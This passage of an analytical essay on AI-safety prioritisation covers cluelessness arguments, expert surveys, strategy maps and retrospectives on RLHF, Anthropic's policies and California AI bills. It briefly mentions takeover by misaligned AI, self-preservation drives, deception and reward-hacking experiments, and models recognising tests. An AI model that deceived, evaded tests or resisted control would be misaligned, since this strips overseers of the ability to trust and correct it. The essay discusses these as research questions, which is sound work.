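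The programme's total effect is the change in each outcome's probability multiplied by that outcome's value, added up over all four. In a favourable case, Rogue falls by 0.020, Benevolent rises by 0.010, Malevolent by 0.001 and Other by 0.009. Their values are 0.7, 2.0, −0.2 and 0. The total is

(−0.020 × 0.7) + (0.010 × 2.0) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = −0.0140 + 0.0200 − 0.0002 = +0.0058.

For an unfavourable case, keep everything the same except the value of the Benevolent future, and lower that from 2.0 to 0.2. The total becomes

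−0.0140 + 0.0020 − 0.0002 = −0.0122.

The programme has exactly the same effect on the probabilities in both cases, but now it does harm.

DiGiovanni rejects averaging the ranges because it replaces an admitted lack of knowledge with an arbitrary number. Taking the midpoint of every range gives about +0.0019, but the midpoints depend on where he happened to put the ends. If the highest value were 1 instead of 2 for Benevolent, and 0.5 instead of 1.5 for Other, the same calculation would give about −0.0006. Those ranges seem no less reasonable than his.

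A more detailed model might narrow the ranges, and DiGiovanni invites people to build one, but he doubts that it would help enough. Ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether takeover happens suddenly or whether the public sympathises with AI systems, divide possible futures into 1,024 categories, and 20 divide them into more than a million. Each category needs its own probability and value, and each still contains very different futures.

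### A good target and a good aim

An action can fail because the outcome it aims at isn't an improvement. DiGiovanni calls protection against this "outcome robustness". An action can also fail because it doesn't bring that outcome about, or because it does something worse along the way. DiGiovanni calls protection against these failures "implementation robustness".

He uses the favourable and unfavourable cases above to illustrate doubt about the outcome, but they also depend on how the programme redistributes probability. With the other numbers fixed, the programme does good only if the Benevolent future is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as Rogue, because only half of the probability that leaves Rogue goes to Benevolent. To isolate the doubt about the outcome, suppose the programme moves 0.01 of probability straight from Rogue to Benevolent. With his ranges, the total then lies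 between −0.008 and +0.02, and its sign depends only on whether kind people would make a better future than the AI systems that replaced them.

In another of his examples, a programme reduces the chance of takeover but can still do harm. Rogue is worth 0.1, Benevolent 0.6 and Other −0.2, and the programme lowers the chance of Rogue by 0.002. If all of that probability goes to Benevolent, the total is +0.0010. If only a fifth does and the rest goes to Other, the total is −0.0003. The programme breaks even when 37.5% goes to Benevolent. So even someone who is sure that the programme prevents takeovers has to ask what would happen instead.

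The two doubts call for different evidence. People can study whether safety research makes companies complacent and whether new researchers come from more useful jobs, but no experiment will show how good a civilisation run by people would be in a million years. Someone concerned mainly with people alive today has little reason to doubt that a takeover would be bad, though she may still doubt that a given programme would prevent one. DiGiovanni's argument is meant for people who give everyone equal weight, including beings in distant galaxies.

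### Whether unknown effects cancel out

MacAskill and others reply that nobody knows whether an action's unknown effects are good or bad overall, so people should expect them to cancel out, as they do for the man who helps the old woman. DiGiovanni argues that this ignorance doesn't make the good and bad effects exactly equal, and that discovering a new consideration should change people's view of those they haven't discovered.

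He gives the example of campaigning for the welfare of AI systems. Someone may favour this at first, then realise that public sympathy for AI systems could help misaligned ones take over. Having found one harm she had missed, she should wonder whether she has missed others like it.

This answer has a gap. Someone who doesn't know which way a coin is biased should expect heads half the time, even though the first toss will change her estimate. Similarly, considerations can balance now even if future discoveries will upset that balance. But people working on AI are like someone who has already seen many tosses. They have discovered many considerations on both sides, and they have to decide what these imply about the ones they haven't discovered.

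Whether the considerations people have missed resemble the ones they have noticed depends on how they came to notice them. Suppose people have thought of ten equally weighty considerations about a policy, six for it and four against. If they notice both sorts equally easily, about 60% of those they have missed should also favour it. If they notice favourable ones twice as easily, the true ratio is 3 to 4, and the share is 43%. If they notice unfavourable ones twice as easily, the ratio is 6 to 2, and the share is 75%. DiGiovanni thinks both kinds of bias are plausible. People who like to act may think more readily of reasons to act, and cautious people may think more readily of dangers. What people read and whom they talk to also affect what occurs to them.

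This is a strong argument against exact cancellation, but it is less convincing when the known considerations are very lopsided. With nine for and one against, even the same bias towards favourable considerations leaves 82% of the missing ones favourable. An opponent could still point to Bostrom's nanotechnology example, in which one new argument can outweigh all the earlier ones.

### Whether good judgement carries over

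Lewis, one of the critics DiGiovanni answers, points out that good forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions. Similar reasoning should therefore give people at least a slight advantage in guessing which actions are better, and that is enough to choose by.

DiGiovanni thinks people can trust such intuitions when they understand how an action produces its effects and have succeeded repeatedly in similar situations. An election forecaster meets both conditions and learns within months whether she was right, but nobody has ever learned the total consequences of an action. A person's sense that a project is good for the universe may reflect the truth or which arguments their friends find interesting.

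Suppose a reasonable person thinks her guesses pick the better of two actions between 48% and 56% of the time. If the stakes are equal on both sides, a rate above 50% supports following her guess, and a rate below 50% supports doing the opposite. Lewis's argument works only if the whole range lies above 50%, and the record of short-term forecasts is weak evidence that it does.

That record is more useful for the separate steps of a plan. Forecasters can estimate whether a law will pass, whether companies will obey it and whether a rival will move abroad, and later check the results. This could narrow some of the probability changes in DiGiovanni's table. It would do much less to narrow the values in the last column, which alone can reverse the sign.

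### Everyday choices

People choose degree courses and jobs without understanding all the consequences, and nobody tells them to suspend judgement. Greaves notes that these choices, and even smaller ones such as whether to give up caffeine, have the same structure as her bednet example, with good reasons on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them. Most people accept that they must choose somewhat arbitrarily, and she regards being paralysed by every such decision as close to an illness. She leaves open whether donors who feel paralysed are making the same mistake or are troubled by something her account doesn't capture.

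DiGiovanni argues that we can't rank actions when the ranking depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in missing details. A pedestrian who wants to get home alive should look before crossing. She knows how cars behave and has crossed thousands of roads, so every sensible way of filling in the details leads to that answer. But whether a safety programme makes the whole future better or worse depends on details that nobody can supply.

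This explains why people can pursue their own goals without being clueless, but it doesn't help them judge everyday choices by total consequences. A bystander who sees a child drowning would have no impartial reason to prefer rescuing it, since the child's survival, like the bednets, has further effects that nobody can weigh. Some philosophers find it obvious that certain actions are impartially better, and would sooner reject one of the premises than give that up. DiGiovanni replies that people can't directly perceive that an action's total consequences are better, because that is a conclusion about a huge number of effects. He can also accept that the bystander should save the child, since compassion is reason enough.

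The claim that this holds for any pair of actions is harder to defend. Suppose someone can either relieve or ignore the pain of a person who will die within the hour, and who is so isolated that nothing in that hour can affect anybody else. The only foreseeable difference is the pain, and relieving it seems better even on impartial grounds. A single case like this would refute the empirical premise as stated. It would help people working on AI very little, since their actions are intended to have enormous effects on others.

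### How much imprecision is reasonable

Greaves takes cluelessness seriously but doesn't think it defeats the case for reducing AI risk. In a 2021 paper that DiGiovanni quotes, she and MacAskill argue that no plausible degree of imprecision undermines the case for prioritizing the long-run future. They think that under every probability distribution in a reasonable set, work to reduce AI risk saves more than 0.001 lives per $100 in expectation.

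That is one life per $100,000, much worse than the bednet charity's figure of about $4,500. But it is a very low bar for work that affects the whole future. If there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, as in the estimate Mogensen cites, a billion dollars would only have to reduce the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion to save lives at that rate. People who disagree about whether the reduction is a thousandth or a billionth can therefore agree that the work is worthwhile.

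DiGiovanni answers that this greatly understates how easily such work could backfire. The large number of future lives makes small harms matter as much as small benefits. If the same billion dollars raises the risk by one part in a trillion under even one reasonable distribution, the set includes a loss of 0.001 lives per $100 as well as the gains. Greaves and MacAskill have a good reply to people who doubt that the benefit is large enough, but to answer DiGiovanni they would also have to show that the expected benefits exceed the expected harms under every reasonable distribution.

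Evidence can help show this for some measures. If studies found that a safety programme didn't make companies complacent or speed up their work, a reasonable person could drop the probability distributions on which the programme raises the risk of takeover. She would still need a view on whether a future run by people is better than one run by the AI systems that would replace them. Greaves and MacAskill could say that it is unreasonable to doubt that the future run by people is better, but that is a value judgement, which no study of companies can establish.

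## How far prioritisation research has come

The argument about cluelessness concerns what anyone could know about an action's total consequences. Prioritisation research compares problems, goals or actions to find where effort does the most good. Researchers in this field usually attempt something easier than predicting total consequences, such as working out which policies would make a catastrophe less likely this century. They have now produced enough surveys, maps of rival strategies and numerical models for outsiders to judge their progress.

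### The survey of intermediate goals

In October and November 2022, Max Räuker and Michael Aird of Rethink Priorities, a think tank that advises funders, ran a survey to find out which goals people in the field support. Open Philanthropy commissioned the work. The team sent the survey to 229 people it thought were knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, and 107 replied. The survey asked for each person's theory of victory, when they expected transformative AI, and their estimate of the likelihood of an existential catastrophe from AI, meaning one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. Respondents also said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and suggested others.

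A respondent's feeling about funding a goal combines several judgements. She might support the goal because it would prevent a catastrophe or because it is cheap and harmless, or oppose it because it would backfire or because governments will pay for it anyway. A funder can learn from such answers that many experts dislike a goal, but needs their reasons to tell whether it is useless or dangerous.

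Rethink Priorities put the results in an online folder, at first for people who asked and by July 2023 for anyone with the link. Readers had to agree to a policy on sharing its contents. These restrictions make sense if some goals are politically sensitive, but they also make the ratings harder to criticise in public than a published ranking.

Nearly half of those invited replied, which is a good rate. But they came from a small field whose members read and advise one another, so their 107 answers are much weaker evidence than 107 independent opinions would be. The answers also predate OpenAI's release of ChatGPT. A member of the survey team later warned at Rethink Priorities that the report might have odd omissions, because events since the survey had opened up new chances to influence policy. The same person still thought the report was a good second-level introduction to AI strategy, and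 two training programmes had put it on their reading lists.

One critic thought a survey was the wrong tool for finding good goals and wanted researchers to reason backwards from outcomes such as human survival, attack one another's ideas, and collect thorough information about the options. That is probably a better way to discover new goals, since survey respondents can rate only goals that are already listed. But the critic accepted that a survey can show people what others think. Open Philanthropy had met a lot of disagreement in private conversations, so it had reason to find out how widespread it was.

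### Surveys since then

Agreement is easier to find on narrower questions. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, asked 51 experts about 50 safety practices for AI companies, such as outside audits and tests for dangerous capabilities. For 49 of them, a majority agreed that companies should adopt the practice. That doesn't settle which practices a company should adopt first if it can't adopt them all at once.

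*Peregrine Report 2025* (2025) collects 208 proposals from 48 experts, who were asked what they would do over the next two years if they had unlimited money and talent. The field evidently has plenty of ideas but needs a way to choose between them.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, did produce a ranking, though only of technical research. They divided the subject into 105 areas, and 53 experts rated the areas they knew on two five-point scales. "Importance" meant agreement that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage. "Tractability" meant agreement that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. Multiplying the two averages gives a score for "promise", which can reach 25. These areas scored highest, with the number of raters in brackets:

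| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| How abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
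| Tests of hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

A single rating could change the order. If one of the three people who rated the first area's importance had given it a 4 instead of a 5, the area would have scored 19.8 and come third. A 3 would have put it last of these five. The fourth area is a safer choice than its rank suggests, because nine people rated it on each scale.

The team mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area, so many of those who replied were rating their own speciality. If researchers in one area are more hopeful than those in another, the ranking will partly reflect that. Only about a tenth of the 515 people invited took part. O'Brien and colleagues advise readers to treat the results as a rough guide. They put more weight on the finding that 52 of the 53 experts gave at least one area a 4 or more on both scales. This supports the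 view that enough is known to start on technical work, although people who have built careers in a field would probably say so anyway.

For another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies, two thirds of them from academics. The answers fell into two clusters. One group sees AI as a controllable tool and tends to think that catastrophic risks are overstated, that future systems will have no goals of their own, and that people can switch off any system that misbehaves. The other sees AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. About 77% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the two groups disagree more about what AI will be like than about whether the subject deserves attention.

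On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers gave an average of 1.29 to the claim that people can always turn off AI systems that behave badly. Academics gave it 2.93 and people in industry 2.71. But very few safety researchers answered. All nine of their average scores are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven did. Most of them came from a single fellowship programme.

The least worried respondents knew least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. The term refers to the prediction that advanced AI systems will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Field concludes that people who want to communicate the risks should start by explaining the basic concepts. The data fit that advice, but they would look the same if people who already worry about AI were more likely to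 read about it.

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk asked attendees where the community should put more or less effort. Of the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, 43 wanted more work on takeovers by people using AI, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents leaned slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, but that result came almost entirely from people who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned towards more. Only 15% picked technical safety research as one of the sub-fields that most needed significantly more resources, which put it tenth of 14, while advocacy and policy came near the top.

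One critic pointed out that the organisers had chosen guests partly for their shared views, recommended memos about human takeover to them, and then polled them. An organiser replied that many had probably answered before reading the memos. The critic also thought people had understood the question in different ways, which would make the average answer hard to interpret. Some may have wanted more of everything, while others may have imagined moving a fixed budget around, which would have forced them to mark something down.

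People outside this community see the subject differently. The Council on Foreign Relations surveyed 350 experts on the future of AI, and one of their main concerns was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them. Someone with that worry would be more suspicious of a goal such as closer cooperation between companies and officials, even if that cooperation made dangerous systems easier to spot.

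### Fifteen perspectives and nine visions

If experts rank goals differently because they start from different assumptions, it helps to set out the assumptions. Matthijs Maas began doing this in 2022 with *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, which divides the field into 15 perspectives. The table groups them by what they have in common.

| Main concern | Perspectives | Advice |
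|---|---|---|
| Learning first | Exploratory | Do research until it is clear how to act |
| Engineering | Pivotal, Prosaic | Prepare to align the first AGI and use it to stop unsafe ones, or improve safety methods on today's systems and spread them |
| Who builds it | Partisan, Coalitional, Containing | Back one careful developer, build it jointly, or make sure that it comes late or never |
| Regulation | Anticipatory, Path-setting, Adaptation-enabling | Write rules for future AI now, set good precedents with today's AI, or keep institutions flexible |
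| Wider conditions | Network-building, Environment-shaping, System-changing | Gather capable people, improve institutions and norms, or change society first |
| Other priorities | Skeptical, Prioritarian | Wait and see, or work on other dangers |
| The unknown | Perspective X | Something that nobody on the list has thought of |

Partisans and Coalitionals can give opposite advice even when they disagree only about how likely a rival is to cooperate. Suppose that a government that leads in AI is deciding whether to share its chips and research with a rival in a joint project, and that sharing gains 10 units if the rival keeps to the deal and loses 8 if it cheats. A Coalitional who puts the chance of cooperation at 70% values sharing at 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 8 = +4.6. A Partisan who puts it at 20% gets 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 8 = −4.4, and advises the government to keep its lead. Evidence about how rivals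 have treated earlier deals would do more to settle their disagreement than another argument about how dangerous AI is.

Maas's own preferences depend on his assumptions in the same way. By default he favours a mix of research, present-day engineering, good precedents, flexible institutions and network-building. If transformative AI were extremely close and the chances of aligning it reasonably good, he would switch to Anticipatory rules and Pivotal Engineering. If alignment looked extremely unlikely to succeed, he would switch to Containing. A change in his estimate of alignment's chances would therefore move him from helping somebody build the first AGI safely to trying to stop everyone from building it.

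One reader identified with ten of the perspectives and thought people should pursue more or less all of them as opportunities arise. Maas agreed that a mixture makes sense under present uncertainty, but pointed out that some of the perspectives conflict. For example, anticipatory regulators want to talk openly to politicians about AGI, while some network-builders would rather avoid the subject.

Maas distinguishes strategic clarity from consensus, where nearly everyone agrees on what to do, and from coherence, where different groups merely avoid wrecking one another's work. A field might manage with coherence but no consensus, which is a much lower standard than people who favour understanding before action tend to set. A reader asked Maas to list the evidence that should make people drop each perspective, and he promised to do so. When someone asked about the series, it had stopped after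 its second instalment and Maas was drafting a longer report.

In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues go further by checking individual goals against nine overall plans. The plans differ in how far governments get involved, how centralised AI development becomes and how the great powers relate to one another. Better cybersecurity at AI companies is desirable under almost all of them. A bigger American lead over China looks less valuable under plans that try to preserve a balance of power. People who disagree about the overall plan could therefore still agree on improving cybersecurity, but their views on the American lead would depend on which plan they favour.

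### What each method can establish

Maps like these come from conceptual analysis, which can show that a plan is inconsistent or depends on something its supporters hadn't noticed. For example, Convergence Analysis argues that a theory of victory has to bring the risk from AI close to zero, because even a small risk adds up over time. With a 0.1% chance of catastrophe every year, the chance over 1,000 years is about 63%. By this standard, nuclear deterrence has only ever been a stopgap. Convergence Analysis also examines three ways to reach safety: a worldwide moratorium, a single well-controlled AI system or agency that enforces safety, and faster progress on defences than on weapons. It doesn't choose between them. Choosing would require knowing whether states would comply and whether defences can keep up, which conceptual analysis alone can't establish.

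Expert surveys can show how far a group agrees and sometimes what divides it, but not that the group is right, since nobody has yet experienced the arrival of transformative AI. Interviews reveal more of the reasoning. In *What should AI safety be trying to achieve?*, interviewees asked how their field might prevent disaster spoke most about technical solutions, a culture of safety among researchers, sensible regulation and a basic science of AI. The interviewer warns that this summary is a personal reading of loosely structured conversations.

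Scenario planning tests whether a policy's success depends on one particular future. *AI Preparedness*, by the think tank CFG, lists twenty policies chosen to strengthen Europe's position in each of five scenarios. It also assesses how urgent, politically feasible and hard to implement each one is. Policies that pass this test could still fail in other scenarios. If each of the twenty had an 80% chance of doing well in any further scenario, on average only six or seven would do well in all of the next five. The result also depends on the aim, because a policy could strengthen Europe in every scenario and still make an arms race worse.

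Forecasting works best on questions that events will soon settle and helps much less with the largest ones. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, specialists and skilled forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Even leaving out seven people who answered zero, the middle 90% of estimates ran from about one in a million to 37%. Expected dates also depend on who is asked. In the 2026 summit survey, the middle half of respondents gave a year between 2031 and 2036 as the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the middle half of the comparable answers for full automation of work ran from about 2045 to after 2120. The definitions differ, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

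A forecast of when transformative AI will arrive can rule out some actions, but it isn't enough to rank the rest. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* notes that slowly growing a large field of experts looks less promising if transformative AI is near. If a new recruit needs eight years to become influential, a forecast of four years removes most of the case for recruiting, but a forecast of thirty years doesn't weaken it.

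Cost-effectiveness models require people to write down every assumption, but the results are only as good as the numbers they put in. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers how much a society should pay to remove the risk of AI catastrophe. The calculation needs the probability of that catastrophe, often called p(doom), and the paper records estimates from 0% to almost 100%. It therefore offers illustrative scenarios based on rough guesses rather than predictions. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that no standard method exists for producing such estimates. A programme that removes a hundredth of the risk lowers it by half a percentage point if the risk is 50%, but by only a thousandth of a point if the risk is 0.1%. The same programme is therefore 500 times as valuable in the first case.

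Models can still show which assumptions matter. At Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson and Joe Carlsmith built a spreadsheet to estimate each country's chance of a decisive lead in AI, how various measures would affect that lead, and the outcomes likely to follow. Karnofsky thought it was hard to follow and probably brittle, and that anyone who relied on it as it stood for important decisions would deserve mockery. The team instead varied the assumptions to look for conclusions that stayed the same and inputs that deserved more study.

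### Six research questions, four years later

In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century* (2022), Karnofsky explained what funders could do with the answer to each question, so the questions give a rough measure of progress.

**How hard is alignment?** This is still open. In 2022 he knew of fewer than ten people trying to produce work that would substantially change readers' minds about it. He also couldn't describe even a hypothetical experiment that would make him confident an AI system was safe. Researchers now run many experiments on deception and reward hacking, which provide far more evidence to debate but haven't settled the question. At the 2026 summit, some people thought developers had largely dealt with the worrying behaviour that training had produced. Others thought current models were meaningfully misaligned, in ways that would be catastrophic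 in more capable ones. Because models may recognise when they are being tested, good results give pessimists little reason to change their minds.

**Which well-defined research projects would help?** This question has been partly answered and shows the clearest progress. Karnofsky wanted projects that address the hardest parts of alignment and that an ordinary researcher could join without adopting an unusual outlook. At the time, some well-informed people thought that at most five people in the world were doing such work. O'Brien and colleagues later listed 105 research areas, many of which experts recommended. However, their definition of severe harm starts at 100 deaths, so an area can score well by preventing accidents or cyberattacks without reducing the risk of AI takeover.

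**What will AI transform first?** Events have partly answered this question. Karnofsky's examples were chemical modelling, persuasion, and law enforcement and the military. AI research itself now looks like a strong candidate, given OpenAI's figures on the research tasks its agents complete alone. It is still uncertain whether automating AI research will change the world before AI transforms anything else.

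**Will AI take off quickly or slowly?** This question is also partly answered. In the fastest of Karnofsky's three versions, an AI system goes within weeks from "not very capable at all" to being able to take over the world. That can no longer happen as he described it, because today's systems are already capable and world leaders are arguing about them, but a sudden jump from present abilities is still possible. In his middle version, an ordinary economy takes five to ten years to become one that doubles every year, or to change in some equally drastic way. In the slowest, people have well over a decade of clear warning. The dispute between Lifland's group and Naam about how fast AI is improving shows that forecasters can't yet say which of these is closer to the truth.

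**Which intermediate outcomes should people prefer?** It is still unclear whether it would be better for one country rather than another to develop transformative AI first, or for it to come five years later. Karnofsky thought funders could usefully spend billions of dollars on bringing about such an outcome once they had good reason to think it beneficial. Delaney and colleagues show that the value of an American lead depends on which overall plan a person believes in. The value of delay depends just as much on how people would use the extra time.

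**What should a developer do when it is close to transformative AI?** In 2022 Karnofsky knew of no plausible general proposal. Now there are several, including MIRI's plan for a worldwide halt, Pachocki's proposal for common limits and the companies' own safety policies. They differ on whether a developer should stop alone, stop only if its rivals do, or carry on with better safeguards. The question is partly answered, in that a company's directors could now choose between written plans instead of inventing one.

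Researchers have made less progress on how to compare outcomes than on what AI systems can do and which projects people could start. This is what one would expect from DiGiovanni's argument, although he would say that even the technical progress doesn't show which projects are better overall.

Karnofsky also advised talented people to work on questions like these instead of looking for entirely new crucial considerations. He thought the effective altruism community had found its top causes and most important considerations very early. The recent interest in human takeover fits this reasonably well, since he was already writing in 2022 about the danger of powerful AI ending up in the wrong hands. If big reversals have become rarer, the field may be more mature than Bostrom's nanotechnology example suggests, or people may have stopped looking for them.

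### Who does this work, and who uses it

When Karnofsky published his questions, much of the field was in or around universities. A Cambridge research centre and a legal research group supported Maas's mapping. Flynn's former employer, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. Much of the later work comes from independent groups such as Forethought, Convergence Analysis and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The last of these produced both the ranking of technical areas and the nine visions.

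Fewer people do this research for a living than author lists suggest. Eight people wrote the technical ranking, but only three gave the institute as their affiliation. Two were independent researchers, and the others came from a college, a school of government and a charity adviser. People at the 2026 summit broadly agreed that AI safety as a whole lacks talent more than money, which suggests that a larger budget would not quickly produce more of this research.

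Karnofsky describes an exercise that led to practical advice. He listed many situations in which a company or government might be close to building transformative AI, and worked out the best move in each. In a wide range of them, protecting the trained system from theft was both extremely important and extremely difficult. This finding helped prompt a public appeal for people to take up careers in information security.

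Later work by other methods has reached much the same conclusion. Nearly all of the nine visions favour better security at AI companies. The technical experts rated several kinds of security engineering, such as controlling access and protecting supply chains, as highly important. They doubted that $10 million over two years would achieve much in these areas, and O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger programmes lasting two to five years. This is about as close as prioritisation research has come to a finding that funders can use, because it gives both a goal and a rough scale. The people involved know one another's work, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, but they did use different methods.

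Influence on governments is harder to trace, because a law has many authors and officials rarely credit a single report. The clearest case so far is AI companies' safety policies, which Karnofsky credits with shaping most AI regulation. These policies grew out of trial and revision rather than any ranking of goals.

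## Whether the effects of past actions were foreseen

Another way to judge whether people can tell good actions from bad ones is to compare the results of past actions with what their backers expected. Several attempts to make AI safer are now old enough for this comparison, and the accidents of 2026 severely strained some of them. Backers can correctly predict an action's first effects but be wrong about whether it helps. They can also get the outcome they wanted for reasons unrelated to their efforts.

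### Training from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback helped turn language models into usable assistants. People pick the better of two answers from a model, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second one rates highly.

Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 because he thought it was the simplest plausible way to get AI to do what people want. He expected the basic version to have problems, since people can't easily judge the consequences of an AI system's actions, and a system that means to betray them may behave well until they can no longer stop it. He wanted to solve the easy problem first so researchers could study the hard ones on working systems.

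His plans for the research were too optimistic. The team needed about 2.5 times as long as planned for each of two goals, a language-model version and a first prototype of something more ambitious. He also expected that methods in which AI systems debate one another, or split hard questions into easier ones, would start working with models about a hundred times smaller than the methods turned out to need.

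OpenAI then used the method in ChatGPT, which analysts at the bank UBS estimated had 100 million monthly users two months after its release. In early 2023 a critic told Christiano that his work had removed an obstacle to selling AI products. The critic thought ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to investment in AI and started a race between Google and Microsoft. Christiano called the investment estimate unreasonable, but could accept it once the critic explained that total investment was $200–500 billion, which makes ChatGPT's share 2–5%. He guessed that the release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic guessed eight to sixteen.

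They still disagreed about how much of this to blame on human feedback. Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because it had a convenient chat window and a much stronger model than earlier chatbots. He thought training it on examples of good conversations would have worked about as well as human feedback. The critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically. Outsiders thought Microsoft had trained it without human feedback, while others blamed its behavior on poor training data.

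Both sides accept that a safety technique became a commercial one, but they disagree about whether this did harm. Christiano thinks somebody would have developed it anyway, and that keeping AI clumsy would have hidden its abilities and made later progress more abrupt. He also thinks losing a week in 2018 did little harm, because few people were then doing much to reduce the risk. The critic worried more about drawing large, less careful companies into the race, which would make AI harder to regulate.

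### Companies founded by people who feared AI

Dario Amodei, Christiano's manager at OpenAI, persuaded him to work with real human feedback straight away. Amodei later left and co-founded Anthropic. Some of OpenAI's founders had feared what a single powerful company might do with advanced AI.

In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz quotes Amodei's defence of the decision. Amodei reasoned that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI, so the important question was how to build it. He hoped for a "race to the top", in which one company shows that a careful practice is affordable and competition pushes the others to copy it. He asks people who accept a job at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them. He says those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

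Some of the copying happened as he hoped. Anthropic (2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety frameworks broadly like its own within months, and Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that now have such frameworks. But Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, and that rivals copy this too. He adds that a company in second place could still set an example of good practice.

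NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that Amodei publicly urged the industry to slow down in September 2026, while METR was still collecting the data that showed his own company speeding up. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which would give it more owners with a reason to want faster development.

It is hard to say how much of the race Anthropic caused. If its founders had stayed at OpenAI, they might have made it more careful, or only more capable. Amodei's account is weak evidence of what they foresaw, since he wrote it in November 2026, when he had a company to defend.

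People still disagree about whether founding the company did good, and the answer depends on an untested claim: Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that this would take many years of slowdown, far more than the US lead over China allows, so it probably needs an international agreement. If Lifland is right, a careful company can't make AI safe on its own, and the best reason for founding one would be its influence on governments and rivals.

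### The promise to pause

Anthropic published its first safety policy in September 2023, and in February 2026 it compared the results with what it had hoped for.

| What Anthropic hoped in 2023 | What it reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Written requirements would push its own staff to build safeguards faster | They did. The company built better filters for dangerous requests about chemical and biological weapons, and switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025 |
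| Rivals would adopt similar policies, and lawmakers might borrow from them | Both happened. California, New York and the European Union now require companies to publish safety frameworks |
| A model that reached a danger threshold would create agreement about the risk | This mostly failed, because tests couldn't show clearly whether a model had reached one |
| Governments would help with safeguards too difficult for one company | This failed. Governments moved slowly and gave priority to growth and competition |

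The forecasts were less accurate for effects further outside Anthropic. The company assessed its own results, but it had little reason to exaggerate the two failures, except that they helped to justify what it did next.

Anthropic's 2023 policy included a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company dropped the commitment in February 2026. An executive said such promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported.

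METR and Karnofsky had foreseen this problem. In 2023 METR warned that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed on, and suggested that companies write exceptions into their policies. Anthropic's first exception covered only an extreme emergency, and a later version covered any case in which a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

Anthropic had not foreseen how people would understand the promise in its policy. One outsider says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to keep its promise even if it later wanted to break it. Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewriting, says he never thought of it that way.

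They had also expected it to be clear when a model crossed a threshold. Anthropic switched on its stricter safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer argue convincingly that the biological risk was low. Nine months and a large laboratory trial later, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Such trials take so long that more powerful models are available before they finish. Karnofsky also noticed heavy pressure inside the company to conclude that models had not reached the next thresholds, because concluding otherwise would have forced a pause. The promise to pause was supposed to make risk assessments matter, but it also made it harder to assess risk honestly.

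Under Anthropic's old policy, the highest threshold for automated research was a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Anthropic had promised to protect such a model against state-backed thieves, which Karnofsky thought impossible in the time available without something like a pause. In November 2026, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded, as Anthropic had, that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also that they had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports that METR's Ajeya Cotra went further, saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If she is right, Anthropic would have had to keep this promise within about nine months of the date it removed it.

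That timing would fit the critics' suspicion that companies give up promises just before they become hard to keep. Karnofsky can answer that a company that won't keep a promise should drop it before the last moment, because waiting until then would look far worse. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to think it was better for the company to be honest about its limits. They like the regular public risk reports Anthropic now promises, but fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. They expect the overall effect to depend on what Anthropic and its rivals do next.

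### A vetoed bill and the laws that followed

Supporters of California's SB 1047 wanted the developers it covered to write safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and answer in court for catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which dropped the heaviest duties and requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois with SB 315 in 2026.

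Supporters of SB 1047 therefore lost the bill but got part of what they wanted. Karnofsky, Anthropic, and Williams and Freund all trace the main requirement of the California and New York laws to the companies' voluntary policies. The failed bill probably helped by making legislators study the subject. But the European Union arrived at a similar requirement without such a fight, which suggests that some law of this kind was likely anyway.

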